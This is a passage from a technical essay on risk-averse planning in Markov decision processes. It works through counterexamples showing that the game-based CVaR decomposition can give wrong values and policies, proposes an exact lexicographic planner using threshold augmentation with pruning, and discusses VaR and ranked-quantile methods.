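In the game, the adversary can change the probability of $s_1$ from ½ to any number $q$ up to 1. Since $\alpha$ and the original probability are both ½, the risk level $y$ in $s_1$ is also $q$. The agent then values the bet at the average of the worst fraction $q$ of its outcomes. For $q$ of at least 0.4, this average is $100 - 60/q$, which is positive only when $q$ is above 0.6.

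| Probability of $s_1$ | Agent's choice in $s_1$ | Average reward |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | Pass | 5 |
| 0.6 | Either | 4 |
| 0.8 | Bet | 22 |
| 1 | Bet | 40 |

The adversary does best with $q = 0.6$, so the value of the game is 4, which no policy achieves.

The error comes from exchanging a maximum and a minimum. Let $J(\pi,q)$ be the average reward of policy $\pi$ when $s_1$ has probability $q$ and the adversary reweights the outcomes within each state as harshly as its remaining budget allows. Then

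$$\max_\pi \min_q J(\pi,q) = 0 \;<\; 4 = \min_q \max_\pi J(\pi,q).$$

The left side is the true problem, in which the agent commits to a policy and the adversary responds. If the agent passes, the adversary makes $s_1$ certain and the average is 0. On the right, the agent chooses after seeing $q$. Making $s_1$ certain would then hurt the adversary, because the agent would bet and earn 40 on average. Choosing second can never hurt the agent, so the game's value is never lower than the best CVaR. When the objective is a cost, the value is never higher than the lowest CVaR, so the game can underestimate the risk but never overestimate it.

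For a fixed policy, only the minimum remains, so there is nothing to exchange. Hau and colleagues give a new proof that the decomposition is correct in this case, and they suspect this is why earlier work missed the problem. The game can also give the right answer when it is used to choose the policy. In the gamble example of the two previous sections, its value of 14 was correct because the agent's best response to the adversary was also the best policy to commit to.

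### A wrong policy as well as a wrong value

In the first counterexample, passing and betting tie at $q = 0.6$ and passing is optimal, so the planner could still return the right policy by luck. In a second example from Hau and colleagues, no tie-breaking rule can help. The agent again starts in $s_1$ or $s_2$ with equal probability, and $\alpha$ is 0.5. It earns 200 in $s_2$ and has three actions in $s_1$. The payoffs below reproduce the values they report.

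| Action in $s_1$ | Reward in $s_1$ | Value in the game at $y = ½$ | True CVaR from the start | Mean from the start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large bet | −600 (25%) or 600 (75%) | 0 | 0 | 250 |
| Small bet | −100 (50%) or 400 (50%) | −100 | 50 | 175 |
| Pass | 0 | 0 | 0 | 100 |

The adversary does best by leaving the starting probabilities unchanged, so the agent reaches $s_1$ with $y = ½$. The large bet and passing tie there at 0, and the game's value is $½ \times 0 + ½ \times 200 = 100$. The planner picks one of these two actions, and the true CVaR is 0 either way. The small bet would give a CVaR of 50 and is the only optimal action for every $\alpha$ between 0.375 and 0.6875, but the planner does not choose it at any risk level.

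The loss has no upper limit. If the large bet wins or loses 2,000 instead of 600, the game's value is still 100 and the tie remains, but the bet's true CVaR falls to −350. Hau and colleagues also show that the failure can occur at any $\alpha$ strictly between 0 and 1.

They name Rigter's *Risk-Averse Bayes-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning* (2021), which extended the game to uncertain models, among the affected work. They do not mention the lexicographic paper, but it relies on the same equality.

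The lexicographic planner therefore also fails on the second example. If we turn each reward into a cost by subtracting it from 600, the small bet has a CVaR of 550, but the planner chooses one of the two actions with a CVaR of 600. If it chooses to pass, the small bet is better on both objectives, because its expected cost is 425, compared with 500 for passing. The switch to a second policy does not help, because the adversary gives no outcome a factor of zero, so the agent never switches.

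### Where the game's value goes wrong

A policy in the game specifies an action for every combination of state and risk level. Godbout and Durand define the evaluation gap of such a policy as its value in the game minus its true CVaR. With rewards, they prove that the gap is never negative. It is zero exactly when some worst-case reweighting of the runs allows the planner to give every point of every run a risk level that meets three conditions:

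- At the end of a run, the level equals $\alpha$ times the factor by which the reweighting multiplies that run's probability.
- The current level equals the average of the levels in the possible next states, using the original probabilities.
- The agent's action is the one the policy prescribes at that level.

Suppose a policy passes in $s_1$ when the level is ½ or lower and makes the large bet when it is higher. If the agent starts with $\alpha = ½$, it reaches $s_1$ at level ½ and passes. The worst half of its runs are those through $s_1$, so the correct reweighting doubles their probability, which requires a level of 1 in $s_1$. But at level 1 the policy would bet. Passing and the correct reweighting therefore require different levels in $s_1$, and the policy's value in the game is 100 although its true CVaR is 0.

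A different policy makes the small bet at level ½ or higher and passes below that. Godbout and Durand calculate that this policy's value in the game is 50, which is also its true CVaR. So the risk levels can represent the best policy, and its value in the game is correct. The planner rejects it because 50 is less than 100. Choosing the policy with the highest value in the game favours policies whose value there is higher than their true CVaR.

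Chow and colleagues' approach was also meant to give the best policy for every $\alpha$ from a single solution. Godbout and Durand prove that this is impossible in general. In the same example, the agent should pass when $\alpha$ is 0.25, make the small bet when it is 0.5 and make the large bet when it is 0.75. The optimal policy reaches $s_1$ at level ½ in all three cases, but a single policy can prescribe only one action there. Godbout and Durand recommend planning for one chosen $\alpha$ and leave open whether a corrected version of the game could do this.

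### What survives

Switching never raises the CVaR of the starting policy, whether or not that policy is optimal. The earlier argument, that a continuation within the VaR adds nothing to the expected excess, does not require optimality. If the starting policy is not optimal, switching may lower its CVaR.

It no longer follows that the first policy minimises CVaR. The switching rule is also in doubt. Rigter and colleagues switch when the adversary's factor is zero, and their proof that a safe continuation then exists assumes that the adversary's factors define the policy's CVaR. An evaluation gap makes that assumption false.

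A safer rule ignores the adversary and switches as soon as the cost so far plus the lowest worst-case remaining cost is within the VaR, since some continuation is then guaranteed to keep the total cost within the VaR. If the VaR is exact, switching is never lexicographically worse than continuing with the original policy. If the original continuation always stays within the VaR, the second policy has an expected cost at least as low. If it sometimes exceeds the VaR, switching removes that excess and lowers the CVaR.

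The published experiments do not show how often the first policy is suboptimal, because Rigter and colleagues did not compare it with an exact solver. They could instead have compared the policy's simulated CVaR with the game's value, which takes less computation. When the objective is a cost, the game's value is a lower bound on the CVaR of every policy, so if the two values match, the policy is optimal up to sampling error. In the cost version of the second example, the game's value would be 500 and the simulated CVaR 600, while the lowest achievable CVaR is 550. The published tables give only the simulated CVaRs.

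### A tie with no rule

The algorithm has a second gap, which would remain even if the game's value were always correct. The evidence for this gap is a hand calculation, not a published paper.

Suppose $\alpha$ is 0.1 and the agent chooses once between two actions. Action A costs 10 with probability 0.1 and otherwise nothing. Action B always costs 10. The worst 10% of runs cost 10 under either action, so both have a CVaR of 10. Their expected costs are 1 and 10, so the lexicographic answer is A.

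The two actions also tie in the game, because the adversary can make A's bad outcome certain by multiplying its probability by ten. Rigter and colleagues' algorithm takes an action with the lowest value, and they state no rule for ties, so it may choose B. Switching cannot help, because B's only outcome keeps a factor of 1.

Breaking ties between actions by expected cost would fix this example. In a longer problem, however, the planner needs the expected cost of the best continuation that preserves the CVaR, and which continuations preserve it depends on the costs already incurred. The game tracks a risk level instead of those costs.

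### An exact method

Bäuerle and Ott's reduction, which tracks the remaining threshold instead of a risk level, avoids the failed exchange. Combining it with action pruning gives an exact lexicographic planner for problems with finitely many states, actions and steps:

1. Add the remaining threshold $y$, which starts at $z$, to the state. Work backwards to find $L(s,y)$, the lowest expected excess, which at the end of a run is $\max(-y, 0)$.
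2. Find every $z$ that minimises $z + L(s_0,z)/\alpha$. The minimum is the lowest achievable CVaR.
3. For each such $z$, remove from every augmented state the actions that do not achieve the lowest expected excess.
4. Minimise the expected total cost over the remaining actions.
5. Compare the results for the different values of $z$ and keep the policy with the lowest expected cost.

The method keeps every policy with the lowest CVaR. Take any such policy and let $z$ be its VaR. At that $z$, the expression in step 2, calculated with the policy's expected excess, equals the lowest CVaR. If another policy had a smaller expected excess at the same $z$, its CVaR would be lower, which is impossible. So $z$ is one of the minimisers and the policy survives the pruning in step 3. Conversely, every policy that survives has the lowest CVaR. For a fixed $z$, both objectives are expected totals on the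 augmented states, so the usual proof of pruning applies. The planner needs to try only values of $z$ that are possible total costs, because the VaR is always one of them.

The gamble example with the added coin toss shows why the last step matters. With $\alpha = 0.5$, the calculation for the relevant thresholds is as follows.

| $z$ | Lowest expected excess | $z$ + 2 × excess | Left after a cost of 0 | Left after a cost of 10 | Lowest expected cost |
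|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9 | 18 | – | – | – |
| 5 | 4.5 | 14 | Safe | Gamble | 9.5 |
| 9 | 2.5 | 14 | Safe, toss | Gamble | 9.25 |
| 10 | 2 | 14 | Safe, toss | Gamble | 9.25 |
| 15 | 0 | 15 | – | – | – |

Thresholds of 5, 9 and 10 all give the lowest CVaR, 14. At $z = 5$, the planner removes the toss because it can exceed the threshold. At $z = 9$, the toss cannot exceed the threshold, so the planner keeps it, which lowers the expected cost. A planner that stopped at the first optimal threshold would still minimise CVaR but would return a policy with an expected cost of 9.5 instead of 9.25.

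The method also handles the two cases above. In the cost version of the three-action example, the best threshold is 400. At that threshold, the large bet and passing each have an expected excess of 200 in $s_1$ and the small bet has 150, so the planner chooses the small bet. In the tie between A and B, neither action's cost exceeds a threshold of 10, so both remain and the planner chooses A for its lower expected cost.

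### What the exact method costs

Ranking expected cost second adds little computation. In each augmented state, the planner can store the lowest expected excess and the lowest expected cost among the actions that achieve it, so one backward pass covers both objectives and every threshold. The total computation depends mainly on the number of augmented states.

That number looks manageable for at least two of the four problems that Rigter and colleagues tested. Inventory control has 21 stock levels, 21 levels of previous demand, ten stages and several hundred possible whole-number profits, which gives roughly three million augmented states. In the betting game, the final amount of money determines the total cost, so the planner needs only about 100,000 combinations of money, stage and threshold. Based on these rough counts, an exact benchmark seems to have been feasible.

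The planner does not need a fixed number of steps if every cost before the goal is a positive whole number. Each step then reduces the remaining threshold by at least 1. Once the threshold is used up, only the expected remaining cost matters, and the planner can solve that part as an ordinary stochastic shortest path problem. The search over $z$ is also finite, because the best policy's VaR cannot exceed its CVaR, which cannot exceed the lowest expected cost divided by $\alpha$. If the lowest expected cost is 30 and $\alpha$ is 0.1, the planner can skip thresholds above 300.

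Costs such as travel times can take any value, so the planner has to round them. *Risk Aversion in Finite Markov Decision Processes Using Total Cost Criteria* (2016) does this for CVaR alone, which it calls average value at risk. It extends the state with the rounded cost so far and the number of steps taken, and ends each run after a fixed number of steps. If rounding changes the total cost of a run by at most 1, it changes the CVaR of any policy by at most 1. Rounding can affect the second objective more, because it can break a tie in expected excess or create a false one, and the planner then prunes the wrong actions.

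*Risk-averse autonomous systems* traces the underlying technique at least to a 1977 paper that proposed a "summary space" for problems with expected utility. *Sample Complexity for Markov Decision Processes and Stochastic Optimal Control* (2026) uses the same structure for static risk measures over a fixed number of steps. It fixes a parameter, then solves an augmented MDP that tracks the accumulated cost. Both papers treat risk as a single objective. Rigter and colleagues described their paper as the first, to their knowledge, to rank CVaR and expected value in sequential decisions. No published planner seems to add the pruning and the comparison of thresholds.

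### Value at risk and ranked quantiles

Risk levels do work for VaR. With rewards, the VaR is the highest $z$ such that at most a fraction $\alpha$ of runs earn less than $z$. Hau and colleagues show that a planner can treat $\alpha$ as an allowance and divide it among the possible states. If state $s$ has probability $p(s)$ and receives level $y(s)$, then

$$\text{VaR}_\alpha = \max_{y}\ \min_s\ \text{VaR}_{y(s)}(\text{reward from } s) \quad\text{subject to}\quad \sum_s p(s)\,y(s) = \alpha,$$

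with every level between 0 and 1.

The planner maximises over both the policy and the division of the allowance, so the order of the two maximisations does not matter. The order does matter for CVaR, because an opponent chooses the levels to minimise the reward.

In the first counterexample with $\alpha = 0.3$, passing has a VaR of 0, because half of the runs earn 0. Betting has a VaR of 10, because only 20% of runs earn less than that. The planner finds this by giving the whole allowance to $s_1$, whose level becomes $0.3/0.5 = 0.6$, enough to cover the 40% chance of losing the bet.

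Hau and colleagues extend the result to any fixed number of steps. They also correct an earlier method for optimising quantiles, whose equations give the upper quantile instead of the intended lower one. The two can differ when the cumulative probability equals $\alpha$. For a reward that is equally likely to be 0 or 1, the lower quantile at $\alpha = 0.5$ is 0 and the upper one is 1.

An exact method for VaR alone does not make it easy to minimize expected cost as the second objective. Suppose that $\alpha$ is 0.1, the lowest achievable VaR is 50, and the safest policy exceeds 50 in 6% of runs. Any policy that exceeds 50 in at most 10% of runs has the same VaR, so the second stage must minimize expected cost subject to that 10% limit, rather than just break ties among the safest policies. Pruning would remove some policies that meet the limit. The best policy may also need to randomize between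 actions.

Li and Sun avoid this difficulty by changing the objective. After finding the best achievable value of the first quantile in their ranking, they keep only the policies that minimise the probability of ending below it. Ordinary pruning can do this exactly. They find each quantile by binary search over the final states, solving a lexicographic MDP for each guess. With 100 final states, this takes about seven guesses per quantile.

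The extra condition can change the answer. Suppose a delivery can be late, on time or early, and the planner ranks the 10% quantile first and the 50% quantile second.

| Policy | Late | On time | Early | 10% quantile | 50% quantile |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 5% | 60% | 35% | On time | On time |
| Y | 8% | 30% | 62% | On time | Early |

Policies X and Y tie on the first quantile, and Y is better on the second. But Li and Sun's procedure selects X, because it compares the policies' chances of being late before it compares their second quantiles. That suits a planner who wants as few late deliveries as possible, but it does not solve the problem of ranking policies by the two quantiles alone.
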